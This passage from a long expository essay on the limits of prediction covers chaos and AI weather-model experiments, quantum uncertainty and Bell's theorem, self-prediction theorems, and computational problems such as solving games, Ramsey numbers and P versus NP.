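Even with a perfect initial measurement (δ₀ = 0), the prediction horizon is finite. A starting error one tenth as large as the forecaster can tolerate gives 99% of that horizon.

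At scales below a fraction of a millimetre, viscosity smooths the air and the ordinary exponential formula applies again, so in principle a forecaster could still extend a forecast by making the starting error extremely small. But by the rough estimates of Valadão and colleagues, in a wind of 10 metres per second with eddies a kilometre across, errors that small double every few milliseconds. Extending the forecast by one second would require a starting error more than 10¹³⁰ times smaller. The random motion of molecules makes this impossible, and quantum uncertainty sets a separate lower limit on the error.

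Pielke, Shen and Zeng (2024) reply to Palmer in *Butterfly effects* that a butterfly in Brazil cannot cause a tornado in Texas, because viscosity, the friction between molecules, dominates at such a small scale. In the simplified turbulence model that Valadão and colleagues use, a disturbance like a butterfly's first shrinks by several orders of magnitude. It later grows again, but by then it may be indistinguishable from the effects of random molecular motion.

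Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether the equations of fluid flow strictly have the property Lorenz described. Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014), in *The real butterfly effect*, consider the property well supported in the range relevant to forecasting, where disturbances are small compared with weather systems but large compared with the scales at which viscosity matters.

The usual estimate of the limit on weather prediction is two weeks. It comes from a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early atmospheric model. Later, more detailed simulations give about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Today's forecasts have not reached this limit. Selz and Craig (2026) explain in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* that current starting errors are large enough to grow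 exponentially, doubling about once a day. Small-scale errors dominate the growth only when the starting error falls to about a tenth of its present size.

### The GraphCast experiment

Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenge the two-week limit with GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. *GraphCast* (2022), which introduced the model, reports that it outperformed the most accurate conventional system on 90% of 1,380 measures. Google DeepMind trained the model on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. GraphCast takes two states of the atmosphere six hours apart, calculates the state six hours after the second, and uses its own output to forecast further ahead.

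A computer can work out how changing any number in GraphCast's starting state would change the error of a later forecast. Vonich and Hakim used this to improve the starting states for midnight and noon on every day of 2020, 732 in all:

1. Start from ERA5's estimate of the atmosphere and forecast two days.
2. Compare the forecast with what the weather actually did, according to ERA5.
3. Change the starting state slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeat up to 100 times.
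4. Lengthen the forecast by three days and carry on from the improved state, until the forecast covers 14 days.

At ten days, forecasts from the improved states had 86% less error on average than forecasts from the original ones, with reductions ranging from 77% to 91%. For 61 of the start times, Vonich and Hakim repeated the procedure at higher numerical precision and extended it to 32 days. These forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns were measurably better than the originals until day 33. They were useful for 27.5 days by the usual standard in meteorology, a correlation of at least 0.6 between forecast and actual departures from normal.

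This was a hindcast. Step 2 uses the weather that the forecast is supposed to predict, so nobody could use the method to forecast next month. The experiment tested whether a starting state exists from which GraphCast follows the real weather for a month, and it found one every time. The grid was coarse, with points about 110 kilometres apart at the equator, so the result applies to large weather patterns and not to individual storms.

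The changes could have worked because they corrected real errors in ERA5 or because they compensated for mistakes in GraphCast. Some evidence supports real corrections. The changes were about as large as the typical errors in estimates like ERA5, and on average they strengthened the circulation in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Weather balloon measurements suggest that ERA5 makes part of this circulation too weak. But GraphCast is itself chaotic, with small errors doubling in about a day. Tiny changes can therefore greatly alter its forecast weeks ahead, and the procedure can search for changes that happen to produce the right forecast.

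To test this, Vonich and Hakim gave the improved states to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather. Its error fell most at day four, by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast on the same day. Some of its forecasts got worse. Part of the difference may be technical, because Pangu-Weather accepts only one of GraphCast's two starting states and leaves out some of the variables.

A second paper by the same two researchers, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (November 2026), weakens the case further. They kept the starting state fixed and adjusted GraphCast's internal weights separately for each of 36 start dates. This cut the error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from adjusting the starting state. The size of the improvement therefore does not show whether the original error came from the starting state or the model.

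Vonich and Hakim then allowed a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both models. GraphCast's gain from the new starting states alone dropped from 79% to 31%, while Pangu-Weather's rose from 14% to 21%. These gains are probably a better guide to how much the method corrects the estimate of the real atmosphere, though a change could also improve both forecasts by offsetting errors that the models share. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain that the month-long forecasts show a longer predictability limit for the atmosphere itself.

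### Do AI models have a butterfly effect?

Lorenz argued that small-scale errors eventually spoil the large-scale forecast. A model in which small-scale errors do not grow quickly cannot refute his argument, however long its forecasts stay accurate.

In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) ran forecasts from starting states that differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty. In a physical model detailed enough to simulate thunderstorms, the differences grew rapidly within hours. In the AI model Pangu-Weather they grew slowly, and after three days the energy of the differences was about 100,000 times too small. If the atmosphere behaved like Pangu-Weather, better measurements could extend forecasts without limit.

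Selz and Craig (2026) tested six AI weather models, including GraphCast, and none reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Errors in GraphCast grew quickly at first, but they were spread evenly over the map, while those in the physical model were concentrated where it was raining. Two other models lost their fast error growth when run on a different type of processor, which suggests that numerical noise had caused it. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) found that four AI models designed to produce many possible forecasts also struggle to reproduce the fast early growth.

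Vonich and Hakim suggest instead that small-scale errors may affect large weather patterns only weakly, in which case AI models lose little by leaving them out. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) ran versions of Pangu-Weather with different time steps. With 24-hour steps, its forecasts were useful for 9.3 days and showed no butterfly effect. With one-hour steps, errors grew much as they do in a physical model, but the forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. They conclude that models trained on coarse data learn how small motions usually affect large ones without inheriting the small motions' fast-growing errors.

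This helps explain why AI forecasts are so good, but it does not settle how far ahead the real atmosphere is predictable. Vonich and Hakim propose trying their starting states in conventional physical models, which would be a stronger test. The most convincing evidence would be useful forecasts of specific weather patterns, made three or four weeks before they happen.

### What remains predictable

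In the doubling example, nobody can tell from a rough measurement of the starting number whether the hundredth number will be above or below 0.5. But for almost every starting number, half the numbers will be above 0.5 in the long run. Many chaotic systems have stable averages of this kind. A notice for a talk at Imperial College London, *Computation and the real world*, makes the same point about weather, which a butterfly may change without changing its statistics. We can be confident that next July will be warmer than next January in London without knowing the weather on any day. Climate projections estimate how the statistics will change, for instance when carbon dioxide in the air increases. They can still be wrong, but mostly for reasons other than the butterfly effect.

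Forecasters can also estimate how predictable the weather is at the moment. They typically run about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states, and trust them more if they stay close together. Palmer reports that aid agencies now use the resulting probabilities to send supplies before a disaster, instead of waiting until it has happened.

Some chaotic systems can be predicted far ahead because errors in the predictions grow slowly. In 1989 the astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated that errors in the positions of the inner planets grow about tenfold every ten million years. An error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today would grow to 150 million kilometres, the Earth's distance from the Sun, in a hundred million years. Measuring the position a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by about thirty million years. Over longer periods, astronomers can give only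 probabilities. In 2009 Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau simulated 2,501 slightly different versions of the solar system for five billion years. In about 1% of them, Mercury's orbit became elongated enough to make a collision possible.

### Steering a chaotic system

Sensitivity to small changes makes a chaotic system hard to forecast, but it also lets small pushes have large effects. In 1990 Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed how to use this sensitivity to control such a system. A chaotic system typically has infinitely many repeating cycles that it could follow for ever if nothing disturbed it. These cycles are unstable, so the system never stays on one, but it eventually passes close to any given cycle. When it nears the chosen cycle, the controller slightly adjusts something, such as a voltage, to push the system towards that cycle, and does so again each time it drifts away.

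One cycle in the doubling example alternates between 1/3 and 2/3. Suppose we can measure the current number to within 0.001 and can also nudge it slightly. When the number comes close to the cycle, we measure how far off it is and nudge it back by that amount. Measurement error may still leave it off by up to 0.001, which the next doubling turns into 0.002. Measuring and nudging again after each doubling keeps the number within 0.002 of the cycle indefinitely, even though the same measurement accuracy allows a forecast of only about nine steps.

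The controller succeeds because she measures the system at every step and needs to predict only the next one. She can often learn how the system behaves near the cycle by watching it, without knowing its equations. Later in 1990, William Ditto and colleagues used the method to make a chaotically swaying metal ribbon move regularly by slightly adjusting a magnetic field.

The method is much easier to apply to a ribbon than to the weather, because the atmosphere can drift off any path in an enormous number of ways, and a controller would have to detect and correct them all. The choice of behaviour is also limited, because small pushes can only hold the system on paths that already exist.

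### How much further forecasts could reach

In ordinary chaotic systems, how far ahead we can predict depends on our instruments and computing power, so resources set the limit. A superhuman AI with better measurements could predict the planets' motions further ahead than astronomers can, though each additional ten million years would require ten times the precision.

If Lorenz was right, the atmosphere also has a physical limit on prediction that no instrument could remove, probably two to three weeks for large weather patterns. Pangu-Weather already makes useful forecasts up to 9.3 days ahead. In 2019, Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated that cutting today's errors in forecasts' starting conditions tenfold would extend useful forecasts in the middle latitudes to about 15 days. A superhuman forecaster could therefore gain perhaps five days there, and more in the tropics. If Vonich and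 Hakim's first interpretation is correct, the gain for large patterns could be more than two weeks.

Much of this gain would depend on better observations, because intelligence alone cannot supply missing data. An AI could still make better use of existing observations, and the GraphCast experiments suggest that some errors in ERA5 can be corrected. It could also improve probability forecasts for weather beyond the horizon.

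## Quantum indeterminacy and the limits of measurement

Quantum mechanics, the theory of atoms and light, often predicts only the probabilities of different results. For example, a carbon-14 atom has an even chance of decaying in the next 5,730 years, and the theory gives no further information about when it will decay. A weather forecaster lacks data that exist, such as the exact temperature over the Pacific at noon, but the data that would determine when the atom decays may not exist. Physicists have argued since the 1920s about whether a better theory or a better-informed observer could predict more.

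### The uncertainty relation

In 1927 Werner Heisenberg argued that nobody can know both the position and the momentum (mass times velocity) of a particle exactly. The modern form of his relation is

Δx × Δp ≥ ħ/2,

where ħ is about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, and Δx and Δp are standard deviations, which measure how widely results spread around their average. To test the relation, a physicist prepares many particles in the same way, measures the position of half of them and the momentum of the other half, and calculates both spreads. No method of preparation makes both as small as she likes.

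Suppose a physicist prepares electrons whose positions spread over the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres. Their momentum must then spread by at least 5.3 × 10⁻²⁵ kg m/s. An electron's mass is 9.1 × 10⁻³¹ kg, so their velocities must spread by at least 580 kilometres per second. A speck of dust weighing a millionth of a gram, with the same spread in position, needs a velocity spread of only 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres per second. Over a year, that adds about 17 billionths of a metre to the spread in its position.

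Heisenberg argued that measuring an electron's position disturbs its momentum. Locating the electron precisely under a microscope requires light of short wavelength, which changes its momentum more. Werner and Farrelly (2019) point out in *Uncertainty from Heisenberg to Today* that he did not distinguish this claim about disturbance from the claim that no quantum state has small spreads in both position and momentum. Physicists agree on the second claim but still dispute the first.

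In *Physical content of Heisenberg's uncertainty relation*, Ozawa proved the disturbance claim for measurements whose error and disturbance are the same whatever state the particle is in, and showed that other measurements can violate it. Later experiments agreed with his more general formula. In *Proof of Heisenberg's error-disturbance relation* (2013), Busch, Lahti and Werner defined error and disturbance differently and derived an inequality of the usual form. Their definitions describe how badly a device can perform over a range of states, while Ozawa's describe what it does to one state. Rozema, whose group ran one of the experiments, thinks Ozawa's definition is closer to what Heisenberg meant, as he explains in *A Note on Different Definitions of Momentum Disturbance* (2013). Ozawa replied in *Disproving Heisenberg's error-disturbance relation* (2013) that some exactly solvable models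 of position measurement break the new inequality too.

This dispute does not affect what anyone can predict. Every measurement leaves the particle in some quantum state, and in every quantum state Δx × Δp is at least ħ/2.

### Why hidden local facts cannot fill the gap

Albert Einstein suspected that particles have definite properties that quantum theory leaves out. In 1964 John Bell found a way to test this idea. The simplest version of his test involves two people who are far apart, Alice and Bob. A source sends each of them one particle of a pair. Each tosses a coin to choose between two measurements, numbered 0 and 1, and gets the result +1 or −1.

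Suppose that each particle carries its results with it, a₀ and a₁ for Alice's and b₀ and b₁ for Bob's. For each pair of particles we can define

S = a₀b₀ + a₀b₁ + a₁b₀ − a₁b₁ = a₀(b₀ + b₁) + a₁(b₀ − b₁).

Since b₀ and b₁ are either equal or opposite, one bracket is 0 and the other is 2 or −2. S is therefore always 2 or −2, and its average over many pairs cannot exceed 2. Alice and Bob can measure only one of the four products for each pair, but they can estimate the average of each product from the pairs on which they measured it, because the coin tosses are independent of what the particles carry. The limit also holds if the particles respond partly at random, because that is equivalent to choosing at random among fixed lists of results.

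Quantum theory predicts a higher value for pairs in certain joint states, called entangled states. With suitable measurement angles, the first three products average 0.71 and the last averages −0.71, so S is 2√2, or about 2.83. The results agree 85% of the time for three combinations of settings and disagree 85% of the time for the fourth. Fixed lists can match this pattern at most 75% of the time on average.

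Experiments confirm the quantum prediction, and Del Santo and Gisin (2026) report in *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* that recent ones have closed all the major loopholes. Bell's argument derives the limit of 2 without quantum theory, so any future theory must also reject one of Bell's two assumptions. One is locality, meaning that neither result depends on what the other person does. The other is that the choice of measurement is independent of what the particles carry.

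Someone who rejects locality might propose a hidden influence that travels faster than light. An experiment with photons 18 kilometres apart showed that such an influence would have to travel at least about 10,000 times the speed of light. According to a theorem, an influence of any finite speed would also allow people to send messages faster than light in certain experiments with three or four participants. Nobody has carried out such an experiment, though Del Santo and Gisin think it is feasible.

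### Whether any further information would help

Bell's theorem does not rule out non-local extra information. The limit of 2 also does not determine how much such information could improve a prediction, for instance by raising the probability of a result from 50% to 75%. *No extension of quantum theory can have improved predictive power* (Colbeck and Renner, 2010) argues that no extra information could improve quantum theory's predictions.

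1. Give Alice and Bob 100 settings each, arranged in a chain that alternates between them, with a small angle between neighbours. Quantum theory predicts that neighbouring settings almost always give the same result, while the first and last settings in the chain almost always give opposite results. The probabilities of an exception, added up over all 200 of these combinations, total only 0.012.
2. Suppose somebody has information that raises the probability of +1 at Alice's first setting from 50% to 75%.
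3. Bob's first setting almost always gives the same result as Alice's, so its probability of +1 must also be about 75%. The same is true of the next setting, and so on to the end of the chain.
4. But the last setting almost always gives the opposite result to the first, so its probability of +1 must be about 25%. This contradicts step 3.
5. The rare exceptions leave room for the information to shift the probability by about 0.6 percentage points on average. With more settings the room shrinks towards zero, so the information is useless.

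Colbeck and Renner extend the result to other measurements by treating the measuring apparatus as a quantum system that becomes entangled with the particle. They assume that quantum theory predicts the right statistics, that it applies to the apparatus at least briefly, and that people can access the extra information at any time. Their most controversial assumption is that a freely chosen setting is independent of everything outside its future light cone, the region that a light signal sent at the moment of choice could reach. This assumption is stronger than Bell's assumption about free choice. Step 3 depends on it to ensure that the probabilities at one setting do not change with the setting chosen far away.

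Critics object that this rules out from the start any theory in which a distant choice affects hidden facts but nobody can use the effect to send a message. Defenders reply that Bell himself described free variables as having "implications only in their future light cones". Other critics question the extension from entangled pairs to all measurements.

The critics are right that the theorem does not rule out hidden facts. But if the probabilities in step 3 depended on a distant choice, anyone with the extra information could see them change and so receive messages faster than light. *Observability and Predictability in Quantum and Post-Quantum Physics* (2024) similarly concludes that an extension of quantum theory can improve on the theory's predictions only if it allows such signals. Information that improves predictions for entangled pairs must therefore either be out of everyone's reach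 or allow faster-than-light messages.

### Missing knowledge or missing facts

If a magnet will deflect an electron up or down with equal probability, a physicist cannot predict which way it will go. The main interpretations of quantum theory disagree about what she is missing.

According to collapse theories, nothing determines the result in advance. The electron's wave, a mathematical object that physicists use to calculate probabilities, collapses at random to one of the possibilities. These theories slightly change the equations of quantum mechanics, so experiments could in principle confirm or refute them.

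In David Bohm's theory, an electron always has a definite position, and the wave guides its motion. In a symmetrical set-up, an electron that starts in the upper half of the wave goes up at the magnet. Its starting position therefore determines the result, but the physicist cannot know that position precisely enough to predict the result. The particles, including those in her instruments, are in "quantum equilibrium", which means that their positions are spread exactly as the wave's probabilities require. If she measures the electron's position more precisely, she changes the wave, and the result at the magnet becomes uncertain again.

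The physicist Antony Valentini argues that quantum equilibrium may have developed over time, much as a gas spreads evenly through a room. Some matter from the early universe might still be out of equilibrium, though nobody has found any. Anyone who did could use it to predict the results of single measurements better than quantum theory does and to send signals faster than light.

In the many-worlds interpretation, the wave function never collapses and both results occur, each in its own branch with its own successor of the physicist. If she knows the complete wave function, she knows everything that will happen. She still cannot say which result she will see, because "she" does not refer to a single successor.

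QBism treats the quantum state as one person's degrees of belief about her own future experiences, and a measurement result as a new event that no earlier fact determined. Brukner's *On the quantum measurement problem* takes the related view that the state represents an observer's knowledge relative to her experimental capabilities.

In 2012, Matthew Pusey, Jonathan Barrett and Terry Rudolph published a strong argument against the view that the quantum state is incomplete knowledge of a deeper physical state, as a weather forecast is incomplete knowledge of the atmosphere. On that view, two different quantum states could sometimes share the same deeper state. They described a measurement on two separately prepared particles, each in one of two quantum states, giving four possible preparations. Each preparation makes a different one of the four possible results impossible. If the pair's deeper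 state were compatible with all four preparations, no result could occur. The argument assumes that separately prepared particles have independent deeper states. It does not affect QBists, who do not think that the quantum state describes a deeper one.

All these interpretations agree that, in ordinary conditions, nobody can predict which way the electron will go. Some single results are predictable. For example, an electron that has just gone up will go up again through a second magnet with the same orientation. Valentini's matter out of equilibrium would be an exception to the general unpredictability, and superdeterminism might be another. Superdeterminism rejects the assumption that choices of measurement are independent of the properties the particles carry, so hidden facts could determine every result. Sabine Hossenfelder has suggested testing it by repeating measurements on small,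 cold systems in quick succession, to see whether the results vary less than quantum theory predicts.

### States that nobody can copy and places nobody can see

A single measurement reveals little about an unknown quantum state. An observer could learn much more by making a million copies of the particle and measuring them all, but in 1982 William Wootters, Wojciech Zurek and Dennis Dieks proved that no machine can copy unknown states.

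Suppose a machine correctly copies electrons in the states "up" and "down". According to quantum theory, if it receives a combination of these states, it produces the same combination of the outputs it would give for each. An equal combination of "up" and "down" therefore becomes an equal combination of "both up" and "both down". If the two electrons are then measured as up or down, they will always give the same result, whereas two independent copies would give different results half the time.

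*Is the Quantum State (an) Observable?* (Busch, 1996) reviews proofs that no measurement can determine the unknown state of a single particle. But someone who prepared the particle already knows its state and can prepare any number of others in the same state.

Other facts are out of reach because of where the observer is. If the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating as the standard model of cosmology predicts, light that leaves a galaxy today will eventually reach us only if the galaxy is now within about 17 billion light years. The observable universe extends about 46 billion light years from us, so we will never see what is happening today in about 95% of it, although we can see light that left there long ago. Observers in those regions can see what happens around them, but they cannot see us as we are now. If the acceleration slowed enough, some of the light leaving those regions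 today might reach us.

### Predicting and measuring oneself

In 1950 Karl Popper argued that no machine could fully predict its own future, even in a universe governed by Newton's laws. One difficulty is that the machine would need a complete description of its own state, including the memory that holds the description, and writing the description changes that memory.

Prediction can fail even without randomness, as with a lamp that turns on when told it will stay off and stays off when told it will turn on. Ismael, in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, considers a mind that knows everything about a deterministic world and has to tell such a device its prediction. The prediction would be wrong, though it could be right if the mind kept it secret.

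Thomas Breuer proved in *The impossibility of accurate state self-measurements* (1995) that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. For instance, a device with 10 bits of memory has 1,024 possible states. Adding one outside bit gives the whole system 2,048 states, so some different states of the whole must leave the device with the same record. The theorem applies to both classical and quantum systems. In *Subjective decoherence in quantum measurements* (1996), Breuer concludes that a measuring apparatus cannot determine whether the joint system of itself and the particle it measures has collapsed. An observer therefore cannot decide between collapse theories and many worlds just by examining herself.

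In *The View from Within*, Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves (2026) ask whether an observer's being part of the world could produce something like the uncertainty relation even without quantum mechanics. In their simple model, classical particles follow fixed laws and observers are made of these particles. If an observer has only partial information about the initial state of her instrument, for example its position but not its momentum, a repeatable measurement can reveal at most half of an object's variables, even if her record captures her own final state completely. The limit disappears if the instrument's initial state is fixed exactly, so in this model being part of the world is not enough to produce it.

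The most general result of this kind comes from the physicist David Wolpert. *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) defines an "inference device" as anything with a setup, such as the question it must answer and the arrangement of its instruments, and a yes-or-no conclusion. A device can infer a quantity if, for each possible value, some setup guarantees that the device will conclude "yes" exactly when the quantity has that value. For example, a weather computer can infer whether noon will be cloudy if one setup guarantees a correct answer to "Will it be cloudy?" and another guarantees a correct answer to "Will it be clear?"

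Wolpert's first theorem is that every device has something it cannot infer, namely its own conclusion. To infer that, the device would need a setup that makes it conclude "yes" exactly when it concludes "no". Rescher's computer has the same problem when somebody asks it whether its next answer will be negative.

The second theorem is that two devices cannot both infer each other's conclusions if every setup of one is compatible with every setup of the other. Suppose Bob has to say whether Alice is thinking "yes", and Alice has to say whether Bob is not thinking "yes". Bob is right only if their answers are the same, and Alice is right only if they are different, so they cannot both be right. At most one device in a group of such independent devices can therefore infer all the others. According to *New proof reveals fundamental limits of scientific knowledge* (Marshall, 2018), Wolpert jokingly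 calls a stronger version of this the "monotheism theorem".

These theorems do not depend on chaos or on any particular laws of physics, and they apply even to devices that can compute more than a Turing machine. They rule out only guaranteed correctness, so a device may still be right most of the time. The definition also counts correct answers that a device reaches by accident, which makes the impossibility results stronger.

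In Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All*, Aaronson says it always seemed obvious to him that being part of the universe limits one's predictions about it, and he doubts that Laplace would have disagreed. In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, Wolpert (2017) calls some of the proofs "almost trivial" and says they are interesting for what they imply.

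Limits on what a device can infer do not rule out a complete theory of physics, although the physicist Philippe Binder thinks they mean physicists can hope only for a "theory of almost everything". The questions a device is certain to fail on are about its own conclusions or those of devices that can infer it, and the laws of physics do not depend on what a device concludes.

### What remains knowable

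A superhuman AI would face all these limits. The uncertainty relation, the ban on copying unknown states and the cosmic horizon are physical limits, so it could escape them only if current physics is wrong. Wolpert's and Breuer's theorems are logical limits and would apply to it in any universe. Even a better theory than quantum mechanics would not bring back Einstein's local facts, unless the choices of measurement are correlated with the properties the particles carry.

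But these limits apply to single results and complete knowledge, so they don't prevent anyone from discovering the laws and the probabilities. Nobody can predict when a particular carbon-14 atom will decay, but in a sample of a trillion such atoms about 121 million will decay in a year, give or take roughly 11,000. The uncertainty relation sets a minimum for the product of two spreads, so physicists can reduce one by increasing the other. Gravitational-wave detectors already do this with specially prepared "squeezed" light. An AI could find better ways to use this trade-off.

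Even if an AI cannot fully predict itself, a second system could correctly predict what it will do, provided that system has enough information and the AI does not learn the prediction and act against it.

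## Problems solvable in principle but out of practical reach

Nobody knows whether White can force a win at chess. Chance plays no part in the game, and a simple program could find the answer from the rules alone by working backwards from positions in which the game is over. The player to move wins if some move leads to a position where the opponent loses, and loses if every move leads to a position where the opponent wins. Otherwise the position is a draw. Chess has too many positions for the program to finish in practice. This is a limit of computing resources, and a method that needs less work could remove it.

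### Checkers, Othello and chess

Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions. *Checkers is solved* (Schaeffer et al., 2007) proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. The proof took 18 years and 10¹⁴ calculations, or about one for every five million positions (The Kurzweil Library, *Checkers 'solved' after years of number crunching*, 2007).

The team skipped most positions by pruning. To prove that Black can at least draw, a search has to consider every move by White, but only one good reply by Black to each. A second search does the same for White. If each player had ten possible moves at every turn, there would be 10²⁰ possible sequences of ten moves by each side, but only 10¹⁰ if one side's replies were fixed. The team also calculated the result of every position with ten pieces or fewer, so the search could stop when it reached one of these.

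No person can check every step of such a computation. The journalist Kenneth Chang reported in 2007 that the computers miscopied a single bit every few months, and that the team then had to restart from that point.

*Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) describes a similar search for Othello on the usual 8×8 board, which has about 10²⁸ positions, and concludes that the game is also a draw. An independent repetition would make this result more certain, since one programming error could invalidate it.

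Chess has about 5 × 10⁴⁴ legal positions, or 10²⁴ times as many as checkers. Computers have worked out perfect play only for chess positions with up to seven pieces. Proving the outcome of perfect play in checkers took roughly as many calculations as the number of positions raised to the power 0.68. If the same were true of chess, a proof would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or 30 million years on a million computers each doing a billion calculations per second. This estimate is crude because nobody knows how well pruning would work in chess.

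### Ramsey numbers

*Study of Exoo's Lower Bound for Ramsey number R(5,5)* (Ge, Jayasooriya and colleagues, 2022) starts from the well-known puzzle of how many people a group must contain to guarantee that three of them all know each other or three are all strangers. The answer is six. Each person in a group of six either knows at least three of the others or is a stranger to at least three. Suppose one person knows three others. If two of those know each other, then she and those two all know each other. If not, the three are all strangers. The other case works the same way. Five people are not enough, because they could sit round a table and each know only the two people next to them.

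The Ramsey number R(s,t) is the smallest group size that guarantees s people who all know each other or t people who are all strangers to each other. Mathematicians have proved that R(3,3) = 6, R(4,4) = 18 and R(4,5) = 25, but nobody knows R(5,5).

In 1989 Geoffrey Exoo found a way to colour every pair among 42 people red or blue so that no group of five has all its pairs the same colour. The Ramsey number R(5,5) is therefore at least 43. Proving that it is exactly 43 would require showing that no such colouring exists for 43 people. There are 903 pairs among 43 people, so there are 2⁹⁰³ colourings, or about 7 × 10²⁷¹. About 10²¹⁹ remain even when colourings that differ only in the labelling of the people count as one.

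R(5,5) is the smallest number of people for which every colouring of the pairs among them in two colours contains five people whose pairs are all the same colour. *R(5,5) ≤ 48* (Angeltveit and McKay, 2017) reports that most people expect the number to be 43, because long searches have failed to find a colouring of 43 people that avoids such a group. The searches found 656 such colourings of 42 people, and any others would have to be very different, since they could not share even a 37-person part with any of the 656.

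The best upper limit on R(5,5) is 46, which Angeltveit and McKay (2024) proved in *R(5,5) ≤ 46* by ruling out every colouring of 46 people that has no red or blue group of five. In such a colouring, nobody could have 25 or more red lines. Because R(4,5) = 25, the people at the other ends of those lines would include either a blue group of five or a red group of four that would make a red five with the original person. The same holds for blue, so everyone would have between 21 and 24 red lines. Each person's red neighbours would also have to form a smaller colouring with no red four and no blue five.

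Listing all these smaller colourings is impractical, since there are about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ for 21 people alone. But Angeltveit and McKay used an equation that relates the numbers of red lines in all the neighbourhoods. It holds only if some people have red neighbours with unusually many red lines among them, or blue neighbours with unusually many blue ones. Only about 376,000 colourings have that many. Their programs tried to fit pairs of these together and found no combination that could be extended to 46 people. This took about 30 years of processor time, and an independent repetition took another 50.

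The bounds for R(6,6) are much further apart, at 102 and 160 in a 2024 survey by Stanisław Radziszowski. The mathematician Paul Erdős used to illustrate the difference in difficulty with a story about aliens who threaten to destroy the Earth unless we tell them a Ramsey number. If they ask for R(5,5), we should put all our computers and mathematicians to work on it, but if they ask for R(6,6), we should attack the aliens first.

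Proving a lower bound takes only one suitable colouring, and AI systems have recently improved several such bounds. *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta, 2026) raised nine lower bounds using AlphaEvolve, in which a language model repeatedly modifies search programs. The largest gain was for R(4,19), from 213 to 219. In October, *Lower bounds for Ramsey numbers* (2026) reported that R(6,8) is at least 135 and R(8,10) at least 345. An OpenAI coding agent found the first colouring for R(8,10) less than two hours after the author first asked it to improve a bound. None of these results changes the bounds for R(5,5). Proving an upper bound requires showing that no suitable colouring exists, which a program that searches for good colourings does not do.

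### P versus NP

Finding the shortest route through a list of places and back to the start has the same difficulty. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip of 855,597 units through 24,978 places in Sweden. Adding up its length is easy, but proving that no trip is shorter took about 85 years of processor time and was finished only in May 2004, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?*

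A yes-or-no problem is in the class P if a computer can solve it in time bounded by a fixed power of the input's length, and in NP if every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check within such a limit. "Is there a round trip through all these cities shorter than this?" is in NP, because a short enough trip is the evidence. Every problem in P is in NP, but nobody knows whether every problem in NP is in P, or whether finding answers is sometimes fundamentally harder than checking them. The route problem is NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP.

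If P = NP and the algorithm were practical, it could settle whether R(5,5) is 43. The question is whether the 903 pairs among 43 people can each be colored red or blue so that no group of five has all its pairs the same color, which amounts to about 1.9 million conditions. The same algorithm could find proofs, because "does this statement have a proof in ZF of at most a million symbols?" is also in NP. Gödel raised nearly this question in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann. The algorithm would also break much of modern encryption. But Axios' *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026) quotes cryptographer Nicky Mouha, who points out that a proof of P = NP might leave encryption unbroken in practice. An algorithm that took n¹⁰⁰ steps would count as fast by the definition of P but be useless even for n = 10.

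In December 2026, Eurasia Review reported that the Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the P versus NP problem as unsolved. Two recent results are closely related to it. They concern 3-SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether n switches can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve at most three switches. Computer scientists widely assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that the time for the worst cases grows like 2 to the power of some fixed fraction of n. In October, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presented an algorithm that refutes this assumption, and OpenAI announced one too. Refuting the hypothesis does not prove that P = NP, because an exponent that grows more slowly than n can still be enormous. If it were the square root of n, a problem with a million switches could take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps.

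In November both companies released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic version of P ≠ NP. For the Swedish map, the algebraic task is to compute a formula that adds up a term for every possible round trip, which is more than finding one short trip requires. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says he lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the 3-SAT result and raised it to 96% after this one. A day later, OpenAI claimed further lower limits on the work some computations require, and Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, writes that he now felt a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off.

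### Short truths with enormous proofs

Some statements are easy to prove in one formal system and provable only at impossible length in another. Gödel announced a theorem of this kind in 1936. Suppose a consistent system T, with basic arithmetic, cannot prove a statement A. For example, T could be ZF and A the statement that ZF is consistent. Adding A as an axiom gives a system that proves new theorems, but it also shortens the proofs of some old ones by more than any computable function can bound. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski later found a short argument for this:

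1. Suppose there were such a bound. Whenever T with A proves a theorem of T in n symbols, T alone would prove it in at most f(n) symbols, where f is computable.
2. For any statement B, T with A proves "A or B" in a few lines, because A is an axiom.
3. If T alone can prove "A or B", it therefore has a proof below a length that we can calculate. A program could check every text up to that length, and so determine for each B whether T proves "A or B".
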